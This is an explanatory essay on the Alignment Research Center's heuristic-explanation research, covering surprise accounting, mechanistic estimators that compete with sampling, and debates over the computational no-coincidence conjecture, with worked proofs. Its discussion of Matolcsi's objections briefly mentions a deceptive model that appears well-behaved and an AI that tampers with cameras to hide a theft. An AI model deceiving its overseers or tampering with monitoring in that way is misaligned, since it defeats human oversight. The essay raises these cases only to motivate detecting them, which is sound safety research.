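If no human reads an explanation, its quality has to be judged some other way. The Alignment Research Center has described its research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification, which proves that a program behaves as specified. Its method of scoring explanations, surprise accounting, draws on both. It measures surprise in bits, with k bits for an event of probability 1 in 2^k. The score adds the surprise of the features the explanation points to and the surprise that remains in the behavior once those features are known. A lower total means a better explanation.

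For example, a random permutation with n = 20 has property P with probability about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵³⁹¹, or about 1.5 million bits of surprise. Suppose someone points out that one of the last 20 wires always turns a 0 into a 1, and that no gate makes it depend on the other wires. The wire passes through 400 gates, and a random gate has a 1 in 35 chance of having this form, which corresponds to about 5.1 bits. The explanation therefore takes about 2,050 bits. Property P then follows with certainty, so no surprise remains and the total falls from 1.5 million bits to about 2,050.

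An "explanation" that merely restated that the circuit has property P would score no better than no explanation at all, because it would only move the 1.5 million bits from one part of the sum to the other. If the circuit was chosen from many candidates, some of the bits need no explanation. The luckiest of 2^k random circuits should show about k bits of surprise by chance, and training also selects among candidates.

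ARC now thinks of structure in terms of compression. The Alignment Research Center overview uses the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed specifies its weights completely, but running that program means training AlphaZero again. Longer programs might produce the same weights in less time, and the author suggests that a sequence of them could serve as the explanation. The author describes these ideas as half-baked.

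### Matching random sampling

Until 2025 ARC had no clear standard for when an estimator was good enough. It now uses random sampling. Anyone can run a network on N random inputs and average the outputs, and the squared error is then typically the variance of the output divided by N. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an algorithm that reads the network's internals can always do at least as well. For every network architecture, an estimator should exist such that, for every setting of the weights, some advice string no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights enables it to meet three conditions for any N:

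- It takes about as long as N runs of the network.
- Its squared error is no greater than that of averaging N samples.
- It works mechanistically.

The advice string could contain the average output instead of an explanation. ARC prevents this by splitting the input into two parts, a context and a remainder. The estimator has to predict the average output over the remainder for a randomly chosen context, and a short string cannot hold the answers for every context.

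ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it usually explains the term as meaning that the estimator never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a crude argument suggests that a network with 100 input bits outputs 0 on average, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts the 100 known cases and leaves the rest at 0, which gives 100/2¹⁰⁰. If the network in fact outputs 1 on every input, this estimate is off by almost 1, and the estimator needs an advice string containing the reason to correct it. ARC believes that a short reason would exist, so the matching sampling principle depends on something like Gowers's principle in exactly the cases where the default guess is wrong.

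The principle also allows for details that occur for no reason. Suppose that only the first ten input bits affect a circuit's output, and that the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those bits. The advice string only needs to indicate that the other bits do not matter. The estimator can check the 1,024 combinations itself. If it has time for only 512, it can assume the rest split evenly between 0 and 1 and still do slightly better than sampling.

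An advice string that nobody can find would be useless in practice. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore has a second version of the principle, in which an explaining algorithm tracks the training process and builds the advice string along the way, taking about as long as the training itself. One reason to start during training is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC hopes to avoid this obstacle by recording each structure as training creates it.

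### What ARC has managed to estimate

ARC's results so far mostly concern networks and formulas with random parameters. In 2025 it reported an algorithm that competes with sampling at estimating the chance that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of all k given random directions. The algorithm takes in the given directions one at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the answer so far. ARC extended the approach to estimating the chance that a random logical formula is true and the permanents of random matrices with entries 1 and −1.

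The most developed result is about multilayer perceptrons, which repeatedly multiply a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and apply a simple nonlinear function to each entry. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of networks with random weights over random Gaussian inputs, without running any inputs through them. Its method, cumulant propagation, carries a summary of the distribution of values from one layer to the next. The summary begins with averages and covariances, like the −1/16 in the four-gate circuit. Higher-order terms measure how far the values depart from a Gaussian distribution, and tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but slower to compute.

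For networks of width n and fixed depth, the paper's best algorithm provably reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling needs n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of about n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to be at most about 1/n².

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They measured the true averages with about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four, for the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed summaries did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows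 without limit. They counted arithmetic operations rather than time, and in their current code, most of the running time goes to minor operations that sampling does not need.

They also tested rare events by replacing the last nonlinear function with one that outputs 1 only when its input exceeds 3. With a budget equal to about 5,700 samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,700. The algorithm had a relative error of less than 30% on events 100 times rarer than that, and it beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer. This is the strongest evidence so far for ARC's hopes of estimating tail risks, though it comes from untrained networks.

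A random network has no learned structure, so the estimator needs no advice string. Its success on random networks therefore does not test the no-coincidence principle, which holds that surprising behavior always has a reason. When the authors used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest the method may have been less efficient because it has good guarantees only for random weights.

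ARC's first serious work on trained weights concerns networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained. In 2025 it reported substantial progress but no complete solution. ARC's overview says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of converting learned structure into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also opened the random case to outsiders through a public contest to improve on its algorithms, run with the competition platform AIcrowd.

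### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. He published his reasons in three posts, with ARC's support. In the first, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he calls the no-coincidence principle the cornerstone of ARC's research and says he finds it dubious but at least somewhat plausible. The example that worries him most is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture states that one exists for every size divisible by four, and mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true. Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple heuristic argument for it. He says ARC must therefore believe either that the Hadamard conjecture is false or that it is true for a simple reason that everyone has missed.

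Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network has absorbed from its training data. GPT-2, an early language model, predicts "Obama" after "Barack", and nothing inside the model explains why, except that the words went together in its data. If an explanation may treat that as a brute fact, some rule must stop it from also treating "the model behaves well when asked to" as one, since a deceptive model could fit that description too. At the time, ARC proposed giving the search for explanations a limited budget and directing it at what mattered. Matolcsi saw no way to do this. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them, and a search rewarded for good explanations might spend its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity.

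He raised a similar problem about goals. We naturally explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent people have the job of putting it there. If we explained the diamond's safety only by saying that a competent AI wants the cameras to show the diamond, the explanation would apply equally well to an honest guard and a thief who tampers with the cameras.

Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about zero, while he understood his former colleagues to put it at 10 to 20%. He wrote in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that either the research direction is unsound or he had failed to grasp some basics after more than a year of trying.

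An ARC researcher replied in 2025 that the best case for the work was a more modest goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that one could convincingly apply to neural networks. The same researcher later agreed that no realistic use for AI safety could avoid the problem of brute facts. In 2026, someone who had just returned to ARC, evidently Paul Christiano, wrote that ARC no longer allows any brute facts about a purely computational system. For instance, it should be possible to predict how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, and to do so more accurately than by playing out games. Unimportant details no longer take up space in the explanation, because the estimator can work them out when needed. ARC allows brute facts only for data from the outside world, where it would look for the simplest set of facts from which the network's performance follows.

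Under the 2025 plan, if ARC could not explain a fact about a network's computation, it could have classified that fact as needing no explanation. The 2026 plan answers the objection about where to draw the line by counting such a fact against the whole approach. Christiano presents this as an advantage because failure would be clear. He has not yet shown that the remaining step, separating facts about the world from the network's own reasoning, can be done, and he says it is not ARC's main focus.

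### How much now rests on the conjecture

In February 2025 ARC thought its research depended at least partly on the conjecture, though it had not worked on it directly for a while. When Christiano returned to lead ARC in the second half of 2026, he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that its plan rests mainly on two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding good explanations of neural networks is tractable. He cited Gowers's principle in support of the first bet and did not mention the computational no-coincidence conjecture.

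The conjecture is narrower than that bet, but in one respect more demanding. Its verifier must reject every advice string for 99% of random circuits, so it has to withstand misleading advice. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not require this of an estimator that matches sampling. For example, a training process might try many random networks and keep one whose average output is extreme by chance. The explaining algorithm, which has access to the training process, can record this in the advice string, and the estimator can use it without checking, even though there might be no short proof of it. The estimates that ARC now pursues could therefore still work if the conjecture fails in some ways, although ARC has said that a false conjecture might lead it to change direction.

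Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an advice string exists, so finding one could still be hard. Christiano thinks explanations very likely exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than finding the behavior it explains. He puts the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

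## The case that the conjecture is true

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no proof of the conjecture and doubts that one is possible. Its confidence comes from an argument about luck, which ARC acknowledges is not how computer scientists usually come to believe statements about complexity classes. Some small experiments, ARC's solution to a simpler version of the problem, and the difficulty of writing down a counterexample also support the conjecture.

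### Luck and selection

To decide whether an improbable fact needs a reason, Jacob Hilton counts the bits it takes to specify the fact. Ten bits can specify one of 1,024 statements. If each statement has a 1% chance of being true, about ten of them will be true by luck, and those ten need no reason. But if a statement takes k bits to specify and expresses a coincidence with a probability far below 2^(−k), the number of statements to choose from can't explain the coincidence, and the no-coincidence principle implies that there is a reason for it.

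The rule works even for someone who searches through statements of every length. Suppose that a k-bit statement counts as outrageous only if its probability is below 2^(−2k). There are 2^k k-bit statements, so the expected number of outrageous ones that are true by luck is at most 2^k × 2^(−2k) = 2^(−k). Summed over all lengths from 20 bits upwards, the expected number is less than one in 500,000. This sum holds even if the statements are not independent, provided the probabilities are reasonable.

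This also supports Gowers's view that the six 9s in a row in the first thousand digits of π need no explanation. The chance that a thousand random digits contain some digit six times in a row is about 1%, so a person who would have been equally struck by any of a hundred such patterns should expect to find one. Paul Christiano makes a similar allowance for neural networks in his 2026 comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He accepts that answering a very specific question about a network, which takes n bits to specify, may require n bits of advice in addition to the general explanation.

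Property P passes the test. For n = 20, it has 1.5 million bits of surprise, more than six times the number needed to specify the circuit.

If circuits without special structure behave like random permutations, passing the test rules out luck. The conjecture also requires that the reason a circuit has property P can be described briefly and checked by a fast verifier, which the test does not establish. A circuit might have P because of some interaction among all its gates that nobody can summarise. ARC believes this does not happen, extrapolating from mathematics, where people tend to find reasons for apparent coincidences.

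David Matolcsi describes how ARC checked that record. He and his colleagues went through many famous theorems and conjectures, and for nearly all of them they found a heuristic explanation that did not seem much more complicated than the statement. The twin prime conjecture was the model case, since its proof would probably be very long but the heuristic argument for it is short. He was unsure about two theorems:

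- The Basel problem asks for the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which is exactly π²/6.
- Jacobi's four-square theorem counts the ways to write a whole number as a sum of four squares, including different orders and signs. The count is 8 times the sum of the number's divisors that are not multiples of 4. For 3 the theorem gives 8 × (1 + 3) = 32.

Both have proofs, so both are true for a reason. Matolcsi questions whether the simplest explanation is as simple as the statement, and he notes that nobody can settle this without a formal language for explanations and a definition of simplicity. The survey covered only statements that mathematicians had found worth studying, and these may have simpler explanations than most statements do.

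Dmitry Vaintrob finished a work trial of about three months at ARC thinking that its attempt to combine logic with statistics could not work. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed his mind, and in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* he explains that the difference between circuits and functions persuaded him. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits, outputs five, and never outputs 00000. A random function would do this with probability about e^(−4 × 10²⁸). But if the circuit's last output bit depends on only three input bits, and each of their eight combinations gives a random result, then the last bit is always 1 with probability 1/256, in which case 00000 never appears. Vaintrob describes a reason as a narrower class of circuits that contains the one in question and in which the surprising property is no longer very surprising. He still expects any sufficiently ambitious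 version of the principle to be false or unprovable.

### What the one per cent allowance is worth

A reader asked why anyone who doubts that NP equals coNP should believe the conjecture. Hilton replied that the difference between 99% and 100% matters a great deal, because almost all random objects look random but a few do not. For example, a long random string of bits almost certainly has between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros, but some strings are all zeros.

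With the one per cent allowance, the verifier only has to detect that a circuit is atypical in a way that could give it property P, rather than determine whether the circuit has P, as it would if no errors were allowed. Hilton suggested that the verifier could start by counting the gates of each type.

For instance, half of the 40,320 possible gates are even permutations, meaning that an even number of swaps produces them. A random circuit with n = 20 has 8,000 gates, so about 4,000 should be even, with a standard deviation of about 45. If the verifier accepts every circuit with fewer than 3,850 or more than 4,150 even gates, it wrongly accepts fewer than one random circuit in a thousand, and it needs no advice string.

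This simple test already handles the circuits used to prove that property P is coNP-hard. For n = 20, at most 39 of the 8,000 gates in ARC's construction change anything. A gate that changes nothing is an even permutation, so the verifier accepts all these circuits, whether or not they have property P. The hardness proof therefore doesn't provide a circuit on which a verifier with the allowance must fail. Defeating such a verifier would require hiding a hard problem inside a circuit that passes every quick test of randomness.

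### Small circuits

Another reader asked why a circuit drawn at random from all the circuits of depth n that have property P should have a short explanation. Neyman, who works at ARC, answered that ARC had experimented with small reversible circuits drawn in this way, and that the structure that gave them property P was obvious on inspection. Vaintrob adds, second-hand, that Matolcsi sampled many circuits by brute force and found that simple surprising properties tended to have explanations. Neither account gives the number of wires or gates, the number of circuits sampled, or the number that had property P.

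In an experiment like this with n = 4, there are 12 wires and 256 inputs that end in four zeros. A random permutation then has property P with a probability of about 1 in 26 million.

A circuit can also have property P because a single input bit determines a single output bit. The input bit is a 0 on one of the last four wires, and every gate it meets passes it to one wire, either unchanged or flipped. If it comes out as a 1 on one of the last four wires, the circuit has property P. A random gate passes a given bit on this way with probability 3/35.

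| Layers (n = 4) | Circuits with a surviving bit | Property P by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (depth n) | about 1 in 28,000 | about 1 in 26 million |
| 16 (ARC's default, n²) | about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 1 in 26 million |

The luck column is calculated as if the circuits behaved like random permutations, which is doubtful with only four layers. Even so, ARC found that a depth-4 circuit with property P is far more likely to have it for a visible reason than by luck. But with 16 layers, nearly every circuit with property P should have it by luck, for no visible reason.

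On the same estimate, surviving bits become more common than luck at n = 7 in circuits of the default depth. At that size, fewer than one in 10⁵² random circuits has a surviving bit, so nobody could find an example by sampling. Other kinds of structure would change these figures, but the difficulty would probably remain. At the default depth, circuits small enough to sample are too small for the no-coincidence principle to apply. The experiments are therefore modest evidence about shallow circuits, and Neyman says they leave large circuits open. He expects the same result for large circuits, again because luck is too improbable.

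### Triangles in a random graph

ARC has proved a no-coincidence principle in one setting, the triangle problem, which it tried before turning to circuits. The problem uses a random graph on three groups of n points, where each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability p, about 1/√n. The graph has about 3n^1.5 edges and about n³p³ = n^1.5 triangles, and the standard deviation of the number of triangles is roughly n^0.75.

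Hilton counts it as an outrageous coincidence if a graph has more than about n^(1.75+ε) triangles, for any fixed ε > 0, which is about n^(1+ε) standard deviations above the mean. The threshold follows from the number of possible graphs, which is 2^(3n²). Under a bell curve, a deviation of t standard deviations has probability of about e^(−t²/2), so once t is well above n, the expected number of graphs with such a surplus is close to zero.

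For n = 10,000 and p = 1/100, the mean is a million triangles and the standard deviation is about 2,000. Some graphs have more than about 42 million triangles, although on the bell curve none should. If we choose 348 points in each group and join every pair of them from different groups, we create 42 million triangles with only about 363,000 edges, in a graph that normally has 3 million edges. As with property P, the graphs that have the surplus for a reason vastly outnumber those that would have it by luck.

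ARC's result is that a verifier exists for this problem, with three features:

- It runs in time proportional to the number of edges.
- For every large enough graph with the surplus, it accepts some advice string whose length is at most proportional to the number of edges.
- The chance that a random graph has any advice string that it accepts tends to zero as n grows.

The time limit is essential, because a verifier allowed any polynomial amount of time could count the triangles and ignore the advice. In the example, the obvious counting method checks about 100 million pairs of neighbours, while the graph has 3 million edges.

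Hilton published the statement, with a hint for the harder case of polygons, but left the proof as an exercise, so the proofs given here are reconstructions. The proof for triangles is very short. Every triangle has a corner in the third group, so if there are n^(1.75+ε) triangles, some point in that group belongs to at least n^(0.75+ε) of them. In a random graph each point belongs to about √n triangles, and for large n the chance that any point comes near n^0.75 is negligible. The advice string identifies the point with too many triangles. The verifier marks that point's neighbours, reads through the list of edges once, and counts the edges that join two marked points. In the example, if there were 42 million triangles, some point would belong to at least 4,200 of them, compared with about 100 for a typical point in a random graph.

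Hilton's hint is to write the count as a trace, the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Let A be the n × n table with a 1 wherever a point in the first group is joined to a point in the second, and a 0 elsewhere. Let B record the edges from the second group to the third in the same way, and C the edges from the third back to the first. The number of triangles is then tr(ABC). The proof has four steps:

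1. **Remove the average.** Subtract p from every entry of A and call the result Ã. The count becomes tr(ÃBC) plus p times the number of two-edge paths that run from the second group through the third to the first. The verifier can work out the number of paths from the number of edges at each point. In a random graph this part is about n^1.5. If it exceeds half of the threshold, or if the graph has more than twice the expected number of edges, the verifier accepts at once.
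2. **Bound the rest.** By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, tr(ÃBC) is at most ‖Ã‖ × ‖B‖_F × ‖C‖_F. The Frobenius norm ‖B‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Since the entries are 0 or 1, this is the square root of the number of edges, about n^0.75. The operator norm ‖Ã‖ is the largest value that u·Ãv can take when u and v are lists of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. For a random graph it is about √(np), or n^0.25.
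3. **Find what a surplus requires.** For a random graph, the bound is about n^0.25 × n^0.75 × n^0.75 = n^1.75, the same exponent as in Hilton's threshold. If tr(ÃBC) is around n^(1.75+ε) and the number of edges is normal, ‖Ã‖ must be at least about n^(0.25+ε).
4. **Write the advice.** The advice string contains a u and a v for which u·Ãv is this large, rounded to enough digits. It takes about n log n bits, fewer than the list of edges. The verifier calculates u·Ãv in one pass through the edges and accepts if the result is above n^(0.25+ε/2). With a probability that tends to 1, a random graph has no such u and v.

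The numbers in u and v are weights on the points of the first two groups. They identify a region of the graph with more edges than it would have if the edges were spread evenly, so the advice string describes a feature that could account for the extra triangles.

### Polygons and permanents

Vaintrob and Bhatt extended the result to polygons with k sides, in graphs whose k groups of points form a ring, probably by a similar argument. The count is now the trace of a product of k matrices. Subtracting the average from each matrix in turn splits this trace into some sums that the verifier can compute by multiplying a vector by one matrix at a time, plus the trace of the product of the centred matrices. This last trace is at most the product of k − 2 operator norms and two Frobenius norms, which for a random graph is about n^(k/4+1). With the same p, a surplus becomes outrageous at about n^(k/2+1/4+ε).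 This threshold exceeds the bound by a factor of about n^ε when k = 3, and by more for longer polygons. An outrageous surplus therefore forces at least one of the centred matrices to have an abnormally large operator norm, which the advice string can exhibit as before.

Vaintrob and Bhatt found that the no-coincidence principle also held for the permanent, even though permanents are hard to compute. The permanent of a square matrix is calculated by choosing one entry from each row and each column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products for every possible choice. A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such choices. Computing permanents exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

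The result for permanents is encouraging for ARC because it shows that a quantity can be extremely hard to compute while its outrageous values still have reasons that are easy to check. The triangle proof nevertheless helps explain why ARC moved on to circuits. Every surplus of triangles, however it arises, produces an overloaded point or an unusually dense region, which elementary algebra can find. Circuits can perform any computation, and nobody has a comparable list of the ways a circuit could have property P. The triangle verifier also had to be given too little time to count the triangles, whereas no known polynomial-time algorithm can check property P. The solved cases show that both clauses can hold together for a reason worth knowing, but they give little indication of whether the same is true of circuits.

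### Why a counterexample is hard to exhibit

An obvious way to attack the conjecture is to use cryptography to build circuits that have property P for a reason that nobody could discover. A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. The lecture chapter *Pseudorandom generators* shows how to build one with a long output from a generator G′ that adds only one bit. The construction applies G′ to an n-bit seed to get n + 1 bits, outputs one of them, keeps the other n as the new state, and repeats for as many bits as required.

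We can start with a circuit that plainly has property P, such as the one made of NOT gates, and replace a few neighbouring gates with different gates that do the same job, using the generator's output to choose the replacement. After many thousands of such replacements, the circuit still has property P. If the scrambling is good enough, nobody who sees only the result can tell why.

This does not refute the conjecture, which only requires that a suitable advice string exist. The person who built the circuit could write one down, consisting of the seed, the original circuit and the scrambling program. The verifier runs the program, checks that its output matches the circuit gate by gate, and finds the reason for the surprising property in the original. Vaintrob raises a similar case with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A circuit may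 then have a surprising property for a reason that only someone with the secret key can check, or even guess. He considers this a serious complication for ARC's programme, and it is one for anybody who has to find the reason, but the conjecture allows the advice string to contain the key.

A counting argument shows that a verifier can accept every circuit that a fast process produced from a short seed and still reject almost all random circuits. The verifier treats an advice string of up to 1,000 bits as a program, runs it for a fixed polynomial number of steps, and accepts if it prints the circuit. For n = 10 there are more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ equally likely random circuits, but only about 10³⁰¹ such programs. Each program prints at most one circuit, so the verifier wrongly accepts fewer than one random circuit in 10⁵⁶⁰⁰. The programs could be much longer, because those at least eight bits shorter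 than the ordinary description of a circuit can print fewer than 1 in 128 of all circuits, which is still within the one per cent allowance.

A counterexample would therefore have to consist of circuits that have property P and that no fast program can print from a description even slightly shorter than the ordinary one. Without the time limit, no such circuits would exist for large n, because property P is so rare that a circuit's position in the list of all circuits with property P would be a much shorter description than the circuit itself. But finding the circuit from its position means working through an exponentially long list. It is not known whether every circuit with property P has a shorter description that a fast program can decode.

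This verifier gives little support to the informal idea behind the conjecture, because a program that prints a circuit may reveal nothing about property P. If the conjecture is true only because of such verifiers, it is true for what ARC calls unsatisfying reasons.

Another reader of ARC's post proposed a general argument that nobody will exhibit a counterexample. A single circuit cannot refute the conjecture, since the polynomial bound on the advice can always be large enough to cover it. A refutation needs an infinite family of circuits whose shortest advice strings grow faster than any polynomial. To be sure that the family is a counterexample, one would have to prove that all its members have property P. That proof has a fixed length, so the advice for each circuit can consist of the proof and the circuit's position in the family. The verifier checks the proof and confirms that the family's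 recipe produces this circuit. The advice then barely grows with the size of the circuit, so the family is not a counterexample.

Neyman replied that the reader's argument works only against constructive proofs. A nonconstructive proof might show that every verifier misses some circuit with property P without identifying that circuit. Mathematicians have long used proofs of this type, such as the counting argument Vaintrob mentions, which shows that most functions have no small circuit. There are 2^1,048,576 functions from 20 bits to one bit, but a circuit of 1,000 simple gates takes only about 22,000 bits to write down. Nearly all of these functions therefore need larger circuits, though the argument doesn't identify any of them. Another gap in the reader's argument is that the verifier must be able to produce the family's members quickly. If the recipe takes exponential time, the verifier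 cannot confirm that a circuit belongs to the family, so it cannot use the proof.

The lack of a known counterexample is weak evidence for the conjecture. Any family of circuits that someone could construct efficiently and prove to have property P would automatically satisfy the conjecture, so we would have no proven counterexample even if the conjecture were false.

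## The case that the conjecture is false

Some objections to the conjecture, from logic and the study of simple programs, would count against any claim that surprising mathematical facts have reasons. Readers raised most of them in the discussion of ARC's post. The objection from complexity theory is harder to answer, because the conjecture closely resembles the claim that NP equals coNP, which most theorists reject.

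### Facts without explanations

One reader argued to ARC that most true statements in mathematics have no explanation shorter than the work of checking them. The reader's example was a cellular automaton, which is a row or grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Suppose someone picks an arbitrary automaton whose description takes 15,000 bits, runs it for 15,000 steps and sees that it has not stopped. The only explanation may be that somebody ran it and checked. On this view, mathematicians find reasons so often because they choose to study statements they find beautiful.

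The reader was relying on computational irreducibility. Stephen Wolfram uses this term, in the section of that name in *A New Kind of Science*, for processes whose outcome nobody can work out faster than by running them.

Irreducibility makes single outcomes hard to predict, but property P concerns 2^(2n) outcomes at once. Suppose a circuit has n = 20 and nobody can find any of its outputs without running it. If the outputs follow no pattern, about a million of the 1.1 trillion inputs ending in 20 zeros produce outputs that also end in 20 zeros, so the circuit lacks property P and there is nothing to explain. In a counterexample, the outputs for these inputs would have to follow no pattern and yet never end in 20 zeros. The automaton that keeps running is not a coincidence of this kind, since many automata run for a long time.

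*Setting the Demons Loose*, a philosophy paper, argues that irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability. Some circuits illustrate this. If one of the last n wires does nothing except flip its own bit an odd number of times, we can predict that the circuit has property P, however irreducible the rest of it is.

Gregory Chaitin's *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* gives a sharper example, which challenges Leibniz's principle that whatever is true is true for a reason. The example is Ω, the probability that a program made of random bits eventually stops. A formal system whose axioms take k bits to write down can settle only about k bits of Ω, so most of Ω's bits are true for no reason simpler than themselves. But the bits of Ω look like coin flips. Mathematicians have even proved that Ω is normal, which they only believe about π. A thousand bits of Ω need about a thousand bits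 of explanation, but any other thousand bits would have been equally likely, so there is no coincidence to explain.

### Truths with only enormous proofs

In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that a stronger formal system can shorten proofs enormously. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems have a proof of length k in the stronger system but none shorter than f(k) in the weaker one. A reader combined this speed-up theorem with the fact that some patterns hold for a very long time before they break, such as Gauss's estimate of the number of primes being too high. The reader argued that it would be an enormous coincidence if these two phenomena never occurred together, so the no-coincidence principle is almost certainly false.

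Hilton replied that neither ARC nor Gowers requires a reason to be a proof. The four-colour theorem shows how different the two can be. Every known proof that four colours are enough for any map relies on a computer to check hundreds of cases. A reader of Scott Aaronson's blog post *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel* pointed out that the idea behind the proof is still easy to explain. The idea is to find a list of local patterns such that every map contains at least one of them, but a smallest counterexample could not contain any. Alfred Kempe's flawed proof nearly succeeded with only a few patterns, which is a good reason to expect that a longer list would work.

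ARC's critic answered that any system of heuristic arguments must have its own version of Gödel's unprovable truths. To use this against the conjecture, one would need, for a given verifier V, a circuit that has property P exactly when V rejects every advice string for it. Gödel's method would build the circuit so that it runs V on a description of itself, with the circuit's input serving as the advice string. Two obstacles stand in the way:

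- A circuit performs only as many operations as it has gates. When V reads a circuit with s gates, it may take s² steps or more, so the circuit is too small to contain the computation.
- Even if such a circuit existed, V could accept some advice string for it. The circuit would then lack property P, and V would be wrong about one odd circuit, which the one per cent allowance permits.

The unlimited proof lengths in Gödel's theorem cannot arise for property P either, because a list of all 2^(2n) outputs is always a proof. Whether a polynomial-length text can replace that list is still open.

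### Luck with a little help

Another reader voted against the conjecture, arguing that with enough chances a coincidence will eventually happen. ARC's count of circuits already answers this objection for circuits without special structure, and the expected number of coincidences among them is negligible even when summed over every n from 20 to infinity.

We should expect Goldbach's conjecture to hold by chance alone, so its truth would not be the pure coincidence that one reader suggested it might be. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) describes Gowers's view that it would be an outrageous coincidence if the conjecture were false.

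The objection from luck is stronger for circuits with a little structure. Suppose again that n = 20, and that four of the first 40 wires never affect any other wire. The inputs ending in 20 zeros then give only 2^36 different cases. The expected number of hits falls from about a million to 65,536, and the chance of no hits rises from 10⁻⁴⁵⁵³⁹¹ to about 10⁻²⁸⁴⁶². More than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits of the default shape have four such wires, so more than 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them should have property P by luck.

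V must accept all of these lucky circuits, which it can do by accepting every circuit that has even one wire with no effect on the others, whether or not the circuit has property P. A random gate has a 1 in 105 chance of keeping a given wire from affecting the other two, and each wire passes through 400 gates, so such circuits are extremely rare. The example therefore does not refute the conjecture, but it shows that V must detect every slight irregularity that could, with luck, give a circuit property P, including kinds that nobody has listed.

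### The resemblance to NP = coNP

Neyman, who has a doctorate from Columbia University's theory group, told a reader that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. His remark reflects conversations with a few professors, not a survey. But the Alignment Research Center thinks complexity theorists should find the conjecture compelling.

The theorists doubt the conjecture because only the one per cent allowance separates it from NP = coNP, and that allowance looks like a small change. For some problems it would make no difference. In 1991 Richard Lipton showed that anyone with a program that computes the permanent correctly for nearly all matrices, in arithmetic modulo a large prime, can use it to compute the permanent of every matrix. They convert the given matrix into several random-looking ones, run the program on those, and work out the answer from the results.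 If something similar worked for property P, a verifier with the one per cent allowance would yield a verifier without it, and the conjecture would be about as unlikely as NP = coNP.

There is evidence that no such simple method works for problems related to NP. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan proved in 2006 that a large class of such methods cannot exist for NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP, unless a tower of complexity classes built on NP collapses, and most theorists think it does not.

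ARC replies, as Hilton did, that spotting something suspicious about a circuit is easier than deciding whether it has property P. This reply applies to much more than the sparse circuits in ARC's hardness proof. A natural way to try to show that V must fail is to translate instances of a hard problem into circuits. If the translation is fast and turns short instances into longer circuits, the instance and the translation program together are a short description of each circuit. V can accept every circuit that has such a description without accepting too many random circuits, so hardness that comes from such a translation does not count against the conjecture.

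### Shrinking the one per cent

Glauber De Bona found a more careful way to ask whether the allowance matters. In March 2025, in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, he started from the weak conjecture, which counts only random circuits that lack property P, and supposed that some verifier V satisfies it. He then used V to build a verifier that makes fewer mistakes. Call a circuit a false positive if it lacks property P but V accepts some advice string for it. De Bona's construction has five steps:

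1. The false positives form a set in NP. A certificate for a false positive consists of an advice string that V accepts and an input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros.
2. Deciding whether a circuit lacks property P is an NP-complete problem, so one can quickly translate every problem in NP into it. There is therefore a fast procedure f that turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C), such that f(C) lacks property P exactly when C is a false positive.
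3. The new verifier reads two advice strings. It accepts C only if V accepts C with the first string and also accepts f(C) with the second.
4. If C has property P, it is not a false positive, so f(C) has property P too. V accepts both circuits with the right advice, and the new verifier misses nothing.
5. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks property P. The new verifier then accepts C only if V also makes a mistake about f(C). Whenever V rejects every advice string for f(C), the new verifier has corrected V's mistake.

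Nothing so far guarantees that V ever rejects f(C). The false positives might all turn into other false positives, which would make the second test useless. De Bona therefore adds an assumption that he calls Reduction-Regularity. It covers every NP set of circuits that all lack property P, provided the set contains at most 1% of the random circuits without P. For each such set, the assumption is that some fast translation of the kind in step 2 sends at least a fixed fraction δ of the set's random members outside the set.

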